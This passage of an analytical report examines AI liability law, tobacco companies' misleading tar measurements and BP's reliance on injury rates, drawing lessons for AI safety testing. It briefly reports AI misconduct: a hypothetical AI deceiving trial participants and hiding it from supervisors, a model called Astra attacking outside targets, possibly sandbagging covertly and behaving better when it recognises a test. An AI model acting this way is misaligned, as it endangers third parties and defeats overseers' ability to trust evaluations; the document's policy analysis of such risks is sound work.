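Gabriel Weil is about as optimistic as anyone about using tort law to govern AI, but in *The limits of liability* (2024) he accepts that claims over misinformation and election interference are unlikely to succeed. Long causal chains also make liability hard to establish. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model and Chinese companies learn from it. OpenAI then feels pressure to move faster, takes less care and releases a system that hurts someone. Meta contributed to the harm, but no court would plausibly hold it liable.

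Harm that comes from competition in general is structural risk almost exactly as Zwetsloot and Dafoe described it. Evidence that a harm came from competition in general is also some evidence that no particular defendant caused it.

Governments can sometimes sue where individuals cannot. The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October were acting for their states. Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the states' claims resemble those Meta settled in August. But a state still has to allege that a company broke a law, and making society worse isn't illegal in itself.

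### Europe's new rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, so it settles the question that Garcia's case left open. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The directive will apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if it refuses, they presume the product was defective. They also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in reasonably foreseeable use. The hospital's patient could therefore win without finding the error inside the model. But the hospital couldn't claim for its lost records, because only individuals can claim under the directive.

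It also limits what a company gains by calling an incident misuse. The maker of a defective product still owes the victim full compensation even if a criminal's actions contributed to the harm. But courts can reduce the award when the victim was at fault, so a European family in the Raines' position could still face the argument OpenAI made in San Francisco.

The Product Liability Directive does little about discrimination, purely financial losses or harm to society. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring fault-based claims, partly by letting courts presume that a company's fault caused what its AI system did. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no way to reach agreement. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for such a law, prompted by incidents with AI agents that included harm during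 testing. Like the AI Act's reporting rules, the Product Liability Directive is a poor fit for models that never reach the market.

### A trillion-dollar disaster and a company with $50 billion

Even a court that chose the right defendant could not make it pay more than it has. If a disaster would do *D* dollars of damage, has a probability *p* each year, and the company can pay at most *A*, then its expected liability is:

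expected liability = *p* × the smaller of *D* and *A*

A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of $1 trillion in damage amounts to an expected $100 million in damage a year. A company that can pay at most $50 billion faces an expected liability of only $5 million a year, and other people bear the remaining $95 million.

Suppose a $20 million safety programme would remove the risk entirely. It would be a bargain for society but would cost the company four times the liability it avoids. The executives may buy it anyway because they don't want to live through the disaster either, but tort law would give them little financial reason to.

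Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles this problem better than strict liability. A company bankrupted under strict liability loses everything however careful it was, whereas a careful company owes nothing under negligence, so taking care can save the firm. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a company worth $5 billion that might cause $200 billion in damage and can choose among three safety programmes. The totals below add the cost of each programme to the expected damages.

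| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Company's total, strict liability | Company's total, negligence* | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $400 million |

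*If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care.

The company would choose the basic programme under strict liability and the advanced one under negligence, so Ramakrishnan is right that negligence improves the incentive. But the comprehensive programme would be best for society. Even if courts demanded that programme, the company would save $140 million by choosing the basic one and accepting the risk of bankruptcy.

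Insurance could increase the amount a company can pay, but only up to a point. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far, but it treats catastrophes separately. The United States covers nuclear accidents in layers. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry together covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. A similar scheme for AI would help compensate victims, but a company that caused a trillion-dollar disaster would still pay for very little of it.

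### Weil's proposal to charge for near catastrophes

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Since nobody could collect damages after such a disaster, he wants courts to award punitive damages earlier, when a smaller accident reveals that a much larger one could have happened. He calls these "near-miss" cases, meaning that the company narrowly avoided a catastrophe, although people do get hurt in the smaller accident.

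In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, or $10 million in total. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion on average.

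0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000, so the developer would have to pay for the risk it took as well as the harm it caused.

If the jury heard only that the trial had a recruitment problem, or that software had malfunctioned, it would award $10 million. It would award the other $2 billion only if someone established that the system deceived its supervisors and that this kind of deception could have ended much worse. The developer's lawyers would therefore have a strong financial reason to prefer the word "bug".

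Punitive damages would be hard to win under existing law. They normally require malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could seldom prove in such cases. Courts also dislike awards that are many times larger than the actual harm. In 2003 the US Supreme Court suggested that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional, and the ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change the rules, but a legislature can't change the constitutional limit by itself.

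Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, also raises practical objections. Small accidents that reliably indicate catastrophic risk may be hard to find. Different juries would reach very different estimates from the same evidence, and a company facing such unpredictable awards might consider lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

Weil replies that every policy on catastrophic risk depends on somebody's estimate, and that a jury at least knows how one real system failed. This fairly answers people who prefer regulation because it seems to avoid guesswork, but not the objection about consistency, since each jury makes its own estimate while a regulator makes one for everybody.

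A deeper problem is that the catastrophe may come before any smaller accident that could serve as a warning. Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if such accidents are unlikely. He also accepts, in the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, that companies might learn to prevent the warning accidents without doing much about the catastrophe. A developer would pay no punitive damages for an AI system that never misbehaved in small ways but would misbehave once the stakes were high enough. Weil proposes higher damages for accidents whose prevention would also reduce the larger risk, but juries would then have to make an even harder estimate.

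In an economic model, Chen et al. find that making companies pay more than the actual harm they cause in ordinary accidents can benefit society, which supports part of Weil's case. But they also find that when research can target extreme risks specifically, liability alone cannot achieve the best outcome and regulation can do better.

Trout proposes that developers of the most powerful models pay the government a fee for each training run, before anything goes wrong, based on the estimated risk. The estimate would come from a survey in which experts give their own answers and predict what the others will answer. Experts would earn more for answers that proved more common than the group had predicted. In theory, they would earn the most by answering honestly. Developers would want to understate the risk, so Trout suggests leaving out a company's own estimate when setting its fee.

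In the earlier example, an accurate fee would be $100 million a year, instead of an expected liability of $5 million. But the survey can only get experts to report what they believe, and they can still be wrong about something that has never happened. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

### Can it be dangerous to know?

Liability ought to encourage companies to measure risk, because they can't avoid paying for harm they don't foresee. Insurers add to the pressure because they want to know what they are covering. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance encourages more accurate risk measurement, though it probably won't work without liability.

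Ramakrishnan, by contrast, fears that the threat of lawsuits will discourage developers from investigating new risks and sharing what they find. A written warning that a company ignored is about the best evidence a plaintiff can have, and can support punitive damages.

Garcia, for example, accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, so carelessly failing to learn of it isn't enough. Conway let the claim proceed partly because Garcia alleged that Google's own employees had researched the dangers of its chatbot models and that internal reports had revealed the problems. The claim would have been weaker if Google had never studied those dangers.

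Skipping tests can also create legal risk. The Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a rival product from Google. If they can prove it, the missing tests will count against the company. The safest legal position may be to run the tests that every competitor runs and no others. A company that did this would do little about risks that nobody has yet put in a category.

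It is hard to tell how often companies behave this way, because a test that lawyers talked a company out of running would leave no public trace. Fear of liability evidently doesn't stop all such work, since OpenAI published long and sometimes unflattering results on Astra's alignment in September 2026, while many lawsuits were pending.

Weil thinks strict liability helps because a company that must pay for harm even when it was careful has a reason to look for new precautions, while negligence requires only established ones. Strict liability should also make internal warnings less of a legal risk, since the victim doesn't have to prove what the company knew. But Ramakrishnan notes that plaintiffs who needn't prove fault have less reason to uncover and publicise a company's decisions. Weil's punitive damages could also make internal warnings risky again. If a safety team had written that a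 system carried a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, its memo would be key evidence in a claim for $2 billion.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring companies to document their safety measures, tests and decisions, and points out that secrecy currently makes it hard to establish liability at all. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, so that defendants aren't afraid to make them. There is no such general protection for a worrying test result from before the accident.

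Under the new European directive, a company can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed this defence. The standard is what the field could have discovered, so a single company gains nothing by failing to look for defects. But a handful of companies do much of the research on the most powerful models, and only they can fully examine those models before release. If none of them investigates a danger, a court may find that nobody could have known about it.

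## What did the tobacco industry's chosen measures hide?

Companies that do most of the research on their own product can largely decide which of its dangers anyone investigates. American cigarette makers were in that position for decades, and lawsuits later made so many of their internal documents public that outsiders can follow their choices closely.

The fullest account comes from a case the US government brought in 1999 under a racketeering law designed for organised crime. The trial lasted nine months and included almost 14,000 exhibits. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired for about fifty years to deceive the public about smoking. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* called the ruling largely a moral victory, because an earlier appeals ruling had kept Kessler from imposing heavy financial penalties.

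Tobacco companies often lied outright, but they also relied on research and measurements that could be accurate and still mislead people. These are more relevant to AI than the lies.

### A committee to study other causes of cancer

In December 1953 the presidents of five cigarette companies met to plan a response to public alarm about smoking and lung cancer. Their public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, advised them to say that more research was needed rather than deny the findings, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies*. On the firm's advice, they founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research.

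The D.C. Circuit summarised the evidence in *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009), which upheld most of Kessler's ruling. The companies agreed not to advertise their own cigarettes as safer than their competitors' or, in the words of the firm's memo, "less likely to cause you-know-what". In January 1954 they bought full-page newspaper advertisements across the country, saying that nobody had proved smoking caused lung cancer and calling for more research. They kept to this position for more than forty years.

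The committee paid for research into other explanations of cancer instead of the link with smoking. Those studies could be sound science, and a company could truthfully say it was spending money on cancer research. A reader could see the problem only by asking which questions the money funded.

The industry also paid for "special projects" through the council to produce favourable results and find expert witnesses for lawsuits. In the table of contents of her opinion in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Kessler (2006) lists these projects under research directed by the companies' "executives and lawyers", along with several special accounts that the lawyers ran.

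Tobacco companies considered some subjects too risky to study openly. They worried that their own research on secondhand smoke would produce damaging results, so they jointly created a research centre that appeared independent. In the 1980s, scientists at Brown & Williamson, an American cigarette company, advised colleagues at British American Tobacco not to pursue certain areas further. One of these areas was inhalation, according to Tobacco Tactics. Researchers needed to study how people inhale low-tar cigarettes to find out whether they were safer.

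People inside the companies had much less doubt. William Farone, who worked at Philip Morris for 18 years, testified that he never spoke to a scientist there who said smoking didn't cause disease. In 1977 one of the company's lawyers sent its president a "warning" that a project sponsored by several companies had concluded that cigarette smoke causes emphysema. In a 1972 memo that SourceWatch reproduces, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, described the strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

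The call for more research was not absurd at first. Kessler dated the scientific consensus that smoking causes disease to the US Surgeon General's report of 1964. But she also found from internal documents that the companies recognised the link while publicly disputing it, which made their campaign a fraud. She did not accept all of the government's allegations. For example, the government failed to prove that the companies had deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes.

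### How a machine smokes a cigarette

In 1966 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising in the United States, told cigarette companies that they could publish tar and nicotine figures if they used a standard test, the Cambridge Filter Method. In this test, a machine takes a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute until the cigarette has burned down to a set length.

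The FTC meant its smoking machine to produce a uniform number that would let smokers compare brands, as it explained in the Federal Register (2008). It did not try to replicate how a person smokes, because no test known in 1966 could do that. Most public health officials at the time believed that lowering tar would reduce lung cancer.

People smoke for nicotine, so if a cigarette gives them less of it per puff, they take bigger, deeper or more frequent puffs, or smoke more cigarettes. Researchers call this compensation. Some smokers also cover the ventilation holes in the filter with their fingers or lips. On the machine, these holes stay open and let in air, which dilutes the smoke and lowers the reading.

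A simple calculation shows how large the error can be. The smoke drawn from the tobacco is roughly:

smoke drawn = number of puffs × volume of each puff × (1 − share of air from the holes)

The figures below are invented, apart from the machine's puff volume. The person with the light cigarette covers half of the holes.

| | Puffs | Volume of each puff | Air from the holes | Smoke drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
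| Machine, regular cigarette | 8 | 35 ml | 0% | 280 ml |
| Machine, light cigarette | 8 | 35 ml | 50% | 140 ml |
| Person, regular cigarette | 10 | 45 ml | 0% | 450 ml |
| Person, light cigarette | 12 | 50 ml | 25% | 450 ml |

The machine correctly measures half as much smoke from the light cigarette, but the two people draw the same amount. Tar intake also depends on the tobacco and the filter, so smoke volume is only a rough guide to it.

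According to evidence at the trial, cigarette companies knew by the late 1960s and early 1970s that low-tar cigarettes did not deliver the low levels advertised. In a 1978 memo, British American Tobacco acknowledged that "a majority of habitual smokers compensate for changed delivery". The company explained that smokers who switch to a weaker brand take in more tar and gas than the figures imply, because they are trying to get their usual dose of nicotine. Farone testified that his supervisors at Philip Morris tried to stop the company from publicly acknowledging compensation.

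Machine-measured tar had fallen sharply since the 1960s. But in 2001 an expert panel working for the National Cancer Institute reviewed evidence that included deaths from diseases caused by smoking, and found no sign that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health.

### "Light" cigarettes and the end of the FTC method

The FTC's guidance covered only plain statements of tar and nicotine. Companies added words such as "light" and "ultra low" based on ranges of machine-measured tar, but the agency never defined or authorised these terms. A smoker who saw "light" on a packet might reasonably conclude that the cigarette was less dangerous, although the machine test did not measure danger.

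The wording may also have affected how people thought about the danger. If they blamed tar, an ingredient that engineers could reduce, rather than smoking itself, each new low-tar brand would look like progress and quitting would seem less necessary. The companies marketed these brands to people who were worried about their health or thinking of quitting.

R.J. Reynolds (2010) argued in a petition to the US Supreme Court that the labels "undisputedly accurately summarized" the levels the FTC's method measured. That may well have been true, but the appeals court had already held that a half-truth can be fraud if a company intends it to mislead, and the companies knew that their customers did not smoke the way the FTC's test machine did.

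The FTC asked the National Cancer Institute for help with its test in 1994 and proposed changes in 1997. Cigarette companies argued for keeping the test as it was, while public health agencies asked the FTC to wait for a broader review. The FTC did not propose withdrawing its guidance until July 2008, when it pointed out that changes in cigarette design had made compensation easier.

Of the 36 comments it received, 27 supported withdrawal and seven, including those from all four major American manufacturers, opposed it. Some of the manufacturers' objections were reasonable. Without a standard test, each company could choose whichever method made its own brands look best, and consumers would have no way to compare brands. Lorillard suggested keeping the numbers and adding a disclaimer such as "results may vary".

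The FTC withdrew the guidance that November, after 42 years. It called the figures "confusing at best" and said it lacked the scientific expertise to design a better test. It had also been in the embarrassing position of warning consumers not to trust tar numbers that cigarette advertisements attributed to "the FTC method". Commissioner Jon Leibowitz complained that companies had decades-old research showing that lower readings did not mean less smoke intake, and had never given it to the agency.

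The FTC adopted the test in good faith, and health officials supported the idea behind it. A measure can badly mislead people even if nobody designs it to deceive them. Companies deceived people later, by continuing to use the number as reassurance after learning what it left out.

### Who compares AI companies with tobacco companies?

Much of the comparison between the AI and tobacco industries concerns research funding. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares large technology companies' influence on AI research with the tobacco industry's influence on public health research. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of academics working on AI, and 97% of those working on AI ethics, had at some point worked for a big technology company or taken money from one.

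These percentages are hard to interpret. "At some point" could include a single award many years ago, and many computer scientists work in industry for the same reason many chemists do. The figures also don't show that the money changed anyone's findings. Hiscott points to studies of other industries in which company funding was associated with results that favoured the company. The tobacco committee's example suggests also looking at the choice of subject, because an honest researcher can still spend a career on questions a sponsor finds harmless.

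There is a little evidence on which subjects AI researchers choose to study. Strauss and colleagues found that universities, like companies, devoted only a small share of their generative AI papers to high-risk everyday uses. Company money could explain the universities' small share, or researchers everywhere could be following the same fashions.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) focuses more on how people use gaps in the evidence. It asks readers to guess which of a set of quotations come from people discussing AI regulation and which from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels. The arguments sound alike, but people can use similar words honestly in one case and dishonestly in another. Hiscott quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later wrote that demanding scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". Green had seen the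 tactic from the inside, but "always" is too strong, since some alarms turn out to be false.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, covers lobbying as well as research. Its co-authors, who include Roel Dobbe, the critic of the term "malfunction", looked for signs that companies were getting public institutions to serve their own interests. According to TUN's *Study*, a press report on the paper, they searched 100 news articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits, and found 249 instances of 27 known patterns of influence.

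Birhane and colleagues found that the most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape and harms the national interest. Someone who fully accepts the danger could make these arguments, because they are about the effects of regulation, whereas tobacco companies mainly disputed that their product caused the harm at all. The count is based on news articles, so it depends on what journalists choose to cover. Zeerak Talat, the senior author, acknowledged that the study cannot show that corporate influence caused citizens to lose power.

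Geoff Mulgan, who writes about public policy, argues in *The AI distraction machine* (2026) that technology companies pay for university centres on AI ethics but never on AI governance, and promote research on model safety as an alternative to legislation. If he is right, they are repeating the tobacco committee's method of paying for respectable research that doesn't threaten sales.

Mulgan's example of a distraction is weak, though. He cites the 2023 British summit that launched what is now the AI Security Institute, but the institute's testers caught OpenAI's Astra model attacking outside targets. A company hoping for harmless research would not want that finding. Mulgan has a better point if he means that such a finding doesn't oblige anybody to act.

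### Where the comparison breaks down

Guest (2026), in *We've been here before!*, argues that much suggests AI companies are knowingly misleading the public, as companies in other industries have done. The tobacco case shows what it takes to prove this. The court relied on a pattern of company research that pointed to a danger, internal memos that accepted it and public statements by senior executives that denied it. The comparisons with AI described here rest mainly on funding, lobbying and similar arguments, which would not be enough to prove knowing deception.

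The public record on catastrophic AI risk looks almost like the reverse of the tobacco case. Cigarette executives denied a danger that their scientists accepted, whereas several heads of AI companies have said that their technology could cause human extinction. These statements aren't denial, though some critics see them as a way to gain influence. OpenAI also published the finding that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra, which is comparable to a cigarette company publicizing the 1978 memo on compensation.

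This openness is evidence, but limited evidence, because companies choose most of what they publish. The tobacco documents came out only after decades and a great deal of litigation, and if an AI company were hiding something similar today, outsiders might not know. The secret would probably be harder to keep, because AI researchers often move to rival companies or criticise their former employers in public. AI companies also disagree with one another far more openly than the cigarette makers did.

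Tobacco and AI also differ in the evidence of harm. By 1953 researchers could already count smokers with lung cancer, so the tobacco companies were disputing harm that had happened. No AI catastrophe has occurred, so an AI company that asks for more research may have an honest reason. That reason is much weaker for harms people have already suffered, such as those in the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide.

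AI also has much larger benefits than cigarettes. A regulator who doubts a cigarette's safety can tell people to stop smoking, and they lose little except the pleasure of it. If a regulator told hospitals to stop using AI, patients might die. That is a good reason to regulate the two products differently, but it doesn't affect whether a safety test measures the right thing.

### The part that survives

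The same measurement problem applies to AI even if every company is sincere. The smoking machine smoked every cigarette the same way, and its readings fell without a matching fall in what people inhaled. AI safety tests also use fixed conditions, and a model may behave differently outside them.

In the hacking exercises with Astra, for example, the model attacked outside targets far more often when the rules did not mention the internet than when they more explicitly ruled out internet access. Both results are accurate, but which one matters to a customer depends on how carefully that customer writes instructions, just as the tar in a smoker's lungs depended on how the smoker puffed. If a company published only the better result, its report would be true but might not describe how the model behaves for most customers.

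A product can also come to suit its test. Hiscott mentions reports that Meta may have submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public ranking and released a different one. That would be worse than a ventilated filter, since the smoker at least bought the same cigarette that the machine had tested. A score can also mislead without any trick by the company. Astra's reasoning sometimes showed that it knew it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will be too good, as the tar reading on a light cigarette was. Unlike a filter, a model could do this in ways that its maker never designed and can't easily find.

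The names for test results deserve the same suspicion as "light". A model that stays below a company's threshold for dangerous capability has done so only on particular tests under particular conditions. If the company or the press then calls the model "safe", they are claiming much more than anyone measured. A government institute's name beside the result could make this worse, as the FTC's name did for tar figures, particularly if the institute had only a few days to test the model.

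Public health researchers eventually judged low-tar cigarettes by the health of the people who smoked them. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be to compare a model's test scores with its behaviour in ordinary use. AI companies hold most of the records needed for that comparison, as cigarette companies held much of the early research on how smokers compensated for low-tar cigarettes. The courts never settled how much of what it knows a company must volunteer. Judge Kessler ordered the tobacco companies to give the public access to the documents they had disclosed in litigation, but refused the government's request to make them publish all the health and safety information in their files.

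## Why did chemical companies with good injury records still have disasters?

Tobacco companies knew that their tar figures misled customers, but a reassuring safety figure misled BP's own managers at its oil refinery in Texas City, Texas. On 17 March 2005 the head of the refinery told supervisors that its safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever". Six days later an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180.

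The fullest account of one such disaster, at a refinery, is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the final report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. Before the accident, the refinery's worker injury rate was a third of the industry average. That rate mostly reflected slips, falls and similar mishaps, so it was a very poor measure of process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases.

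### How the tower overflowed

On the morning of 23 March, workers were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without letting any out. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet high, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. The tower then overflowed, and liquid shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it off safely. The liquid formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The dead were all contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the base of the stack.

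BP's final report stressed that staff had failed to follow procedures, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). But the CSB found that liquid had risen above the range of the tower's gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups in the previous five years. Managers also knew before this start-up that the gauge was faulty, and nobody repaired it. "Personnel failure" accurately described what happened on that shift, but a company that acted only on that label would have retrained a few operators and kept the gauge, the stack and the trailers.

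### What an injury rate counts

American companies calculate the rate like this:

injury rate = recordable injuries and illnesses × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The injury rate is the number of injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. A plant with 2,000 full-time employees and 20 injuries in a year therefore has a rate of 1. The rate would still be 1 if three of those employees also died, because it excludes deaths. Three workers died at Texas City in 2004. That July, two months after the first of them died in a fall, the site reported its "best ever" injury rate to a visiting BP executive.

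Adding deaths to the rate wouldn't solve the problem. Hopkins (2009), who studies industrial accidents, notes that most workplace injuries and deaths come from hazards such as falls and vehicles, so injury and death rates mainly measure how well a company controls those hazards. Suppose a plant has 50 injuries a year, 48 of them ordinary and two from leaks or fires. It halves the ordinary injuries by enforcing seat belt and handrail use, while poor maintenance doubles the injuries from leaks and fires. Managers would see total injuries fall 44%, from 50 to 28, even though an explosion had become more likely.

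After the accident BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel after James Baker, the former secretary of state. It examined BP's five American refineries and found that the company had made real progress in reducing everyday injuries, but had "mistakenly interpreted" this progress as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. The panel found serious weaknesses at all five refineries, and noted that other companies also judged process safety by injury rates.

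### The numbers that were getting worse

BP had better measures of catastrophic risk than its injury rate. Leaks and other releases at Texas City rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, according to Baker panel figures that the CSB cites. Over the same period, the share of process-safety tasks that staff completed on time fell from 95% to 79%. In late 2004, consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and reported an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers told the consultants that managers worried too much about seat belts. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months.

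After three incidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, the company's engineers had already written in a 2004 article that measures such as days away from work are a poor guide to process safety. One of those engineers was the process safety manager at Texas City.

Nobody acted on this partly because of how BP awarded bonuses. In the refinery's bonus plan, cutting costs counted for 50% and safety for 10%, and in 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the injury rate. Completing process-safety tasks had also counted towards bonuses until BP removed it from the formula in 2003. The process safety manager said the completion rate had fallen since then. This suggests that the bonus change contributed, but budgets were also tight, so it may not explain the whole decline.

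A senior BP safety executive told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that BP's leaders had considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because the injury rate had improved.

Labels also affected which warnings reached the safety staff. The stack and drum that failed in 2005 had been involved in eight earlier incidents. BP's staff recorded five of them as environmental releases and did not enter the other three in any company database. They investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. Someone who handles an environmental release will want to know how much escaped and whether to tell the authorities, and may never ask why the drum overflowed.

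The CSB blamed cost-cutting, including targets to cut budgets by 25% in 1999 and again in 2005, but the Baker panel said it lacked the information to conclude whether BP had ever intentionally withheld safety funding to save money. Both could be right, because a company can underfund maintenance without anyone deciding to make a plant dangerous.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety law, relied on the same proxy as BP and concentrated on sites with high injury rates. After an explosion killed 23 people at a Phillips plant in 1989, OSHA had promised to consider the risk of catastrophe when setting priorities. Yet the CSB found that federal inspectors carried out no planned, comprehensive process-safety inspections at oil refineries from 1995 until the Texas City explosion. A low injury rate therefore both reassured BP and made an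 inspection less likely.

### Four tiers, from explosions to overdue repairs

The CSB asked the steelworkers' union and the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, to write a standard for measuring process safety. API published the resulting standard, *Recommended Practice 754*, in 2010 and most recently revised it in 2021. It sorts events into four tiers. The dollar thresholds below come from *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), a guide by CCPS, an industry-backed engineering group.

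| Tier | What a company counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences | A fire that costs the company at least $100,000 |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A fire that costs between $2,500 and $100,000 |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Liquid rises past a tower's safe level, and an operator notices in time |
| 4 | Weak management and operating discipline | The repair of a faulty level gauge is overdue |

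The tiers leave out ordinary injuries. If a worker falls off a ladder beside a distillation tower, the fall doesn't count unless a chemical release caused it.

Engineers call Tiers 1 and 2 "lagging" indicators, because they describe harm that has already happened, and Tiers 3 and 4 "leading" ones. The tiers are based on the idea that a plant has several barriers against disaster, such as gauges, alarms, relief valves and trained staff. Each barrier has gaps, and a disaster happens when the gaps line up. Tier 3 counts the times something got through one barrier and was stopped by another. Tier 4 indicators are used to find the gaps themselves. Keim, who testified about the standard for API, gave overdue safety actions, training, equipment checks and emergency drills as examples of Tier 4 indicators.

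At Texas City, the repeated overfilling of the tower during start-ups would have counted as a Tier 3 warning, and the broken gauge would have fallen in Tier 4.

### Do the indicators predict accidents?

The evidence that process safety indicators can predict incidents is much weaker than Azizi (2016) suggests. Azizi, who worked for a safety consultancy, tells plant managers in *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators* that a good set of indicators "will serve as your crystal ball".

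The most serious accidents are too rare to reveal a trend at a single site. Gomez (2012), in *Summary of CSB Evaluation of ANSI/API Recommended Practice 754*, reported a statistician's estimate that a refinery with 2,000 workers would have one or two Tier 1 events a year. About 80% of American refineries have fewer than 1,000 workers. Suppose a refinery's average doubles from one event a year to two. If the events are independent, it still has a 41% chance of having no more than one in the next year. A refinery whose average stays at one has a 26% chance of having two or more. So a refinery that has become more dangerous can easily have fewer events in a given year than one that hasn't.

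Tiers 3 and 4 provide many more events to count. But each company defines them for itself and keeps most of the results private, so outsiders can't compare refineries. Gomez also objected that the standard leaves out some leaks where the controls worked as designed. The AI Incident Database has a similar gap, since it usually excludes harm that a system's safeguards prevented.

The union left the standard-writing committee in 2009 in protest at its unbalanced membership, and managers made up a large majority of those who remained. In October 2022 the CSB closed its recommendation as an acceptable alternative to what it had asked for, but regretted that the committee had included no regulators, community leaders or environmental groups (CSB, *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, 2022).

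If leading indicators work, a bad year in Tier 4 should tend to come before more incidents in Tiers 1 and 2. Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues reviewed the literature in *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?* (2019) and found little published empirical research on such indicators. They concluded that nobody had yet demonstrated a logical connection between leading and lagging indicators.

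Texas City fits the theory, because leaks increased and unfinished safety tasks piled up before the explosion. But investigators looked at those numbers because the refinery had exploded. To judge how well the indicators predict disasters, someone would also have to look at refineries where leaks rose by half and no disaster followed.

It is just as hard to tell whether the indicators have made plants safer. By April 2025, companies and other bodies had closed 25 of the CSB's 26 recommendations on Texas City, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025). But in 2022 a naphtha release and fire killed two workers at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, one of the five refineries the Baker panel had criticised in 2007. CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025) connects that accident with Texas City. One fire doesn't show that the indicators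 failed, since nobody knows how many fires they prevented. The four tiers are clearly better than the injury rate in that they measure the right kind of hazard, but their value as a forecast is unproven.

### Bhopal and the sabotage theory

At Texas City, "personnel failure" drew attention to a shift's mistakes. After a much worse disaster, Union Carbide drew attention to one worker's intentions.

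On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of toxic methyl isocyanate gas that killed several thousand people. Water had entered a storage tank and started a violent reaction. Union Carbide, the American company that owned just over half of the plant's operator, said that a disgruntled worker had deliberately connected a hose to the tank. Consultants it had hired argued in 1988 that this was the only plausible way for so much water to get in, and that other workers had altered records to cover it up. Critics thought it more likely that water had leaked in while workers were washing out nearby pipes. No court convicted anyone of sabotage. In 2010 an Indian court convicted seven former officials of the operator of causing death by negligence.

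Sabotage might explain how the water got into the tank, but it would leave most of the disaster unexplained. The plant was storing about 40 tonnes of the chemical beside a crowded city. Managers had shut down the tank's refrigeration, and the flare that should have burned off escaping gas was out of service. The equipment for neutralising the gas could not handle such a large release. These were weaknesses however the water got in. A plant that handles a chemical this dangerous has to be able to withstand a mistake or sabotage by an employee.

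Calling a chemical disaster "sabotage" is much like an AI company calling a harm "misuse". Even if someone meant harm and the company deserves less blame as a result, somebody still has to investigate why one person could do so much damage.

### PFAS and the chemicals that nobody had to test

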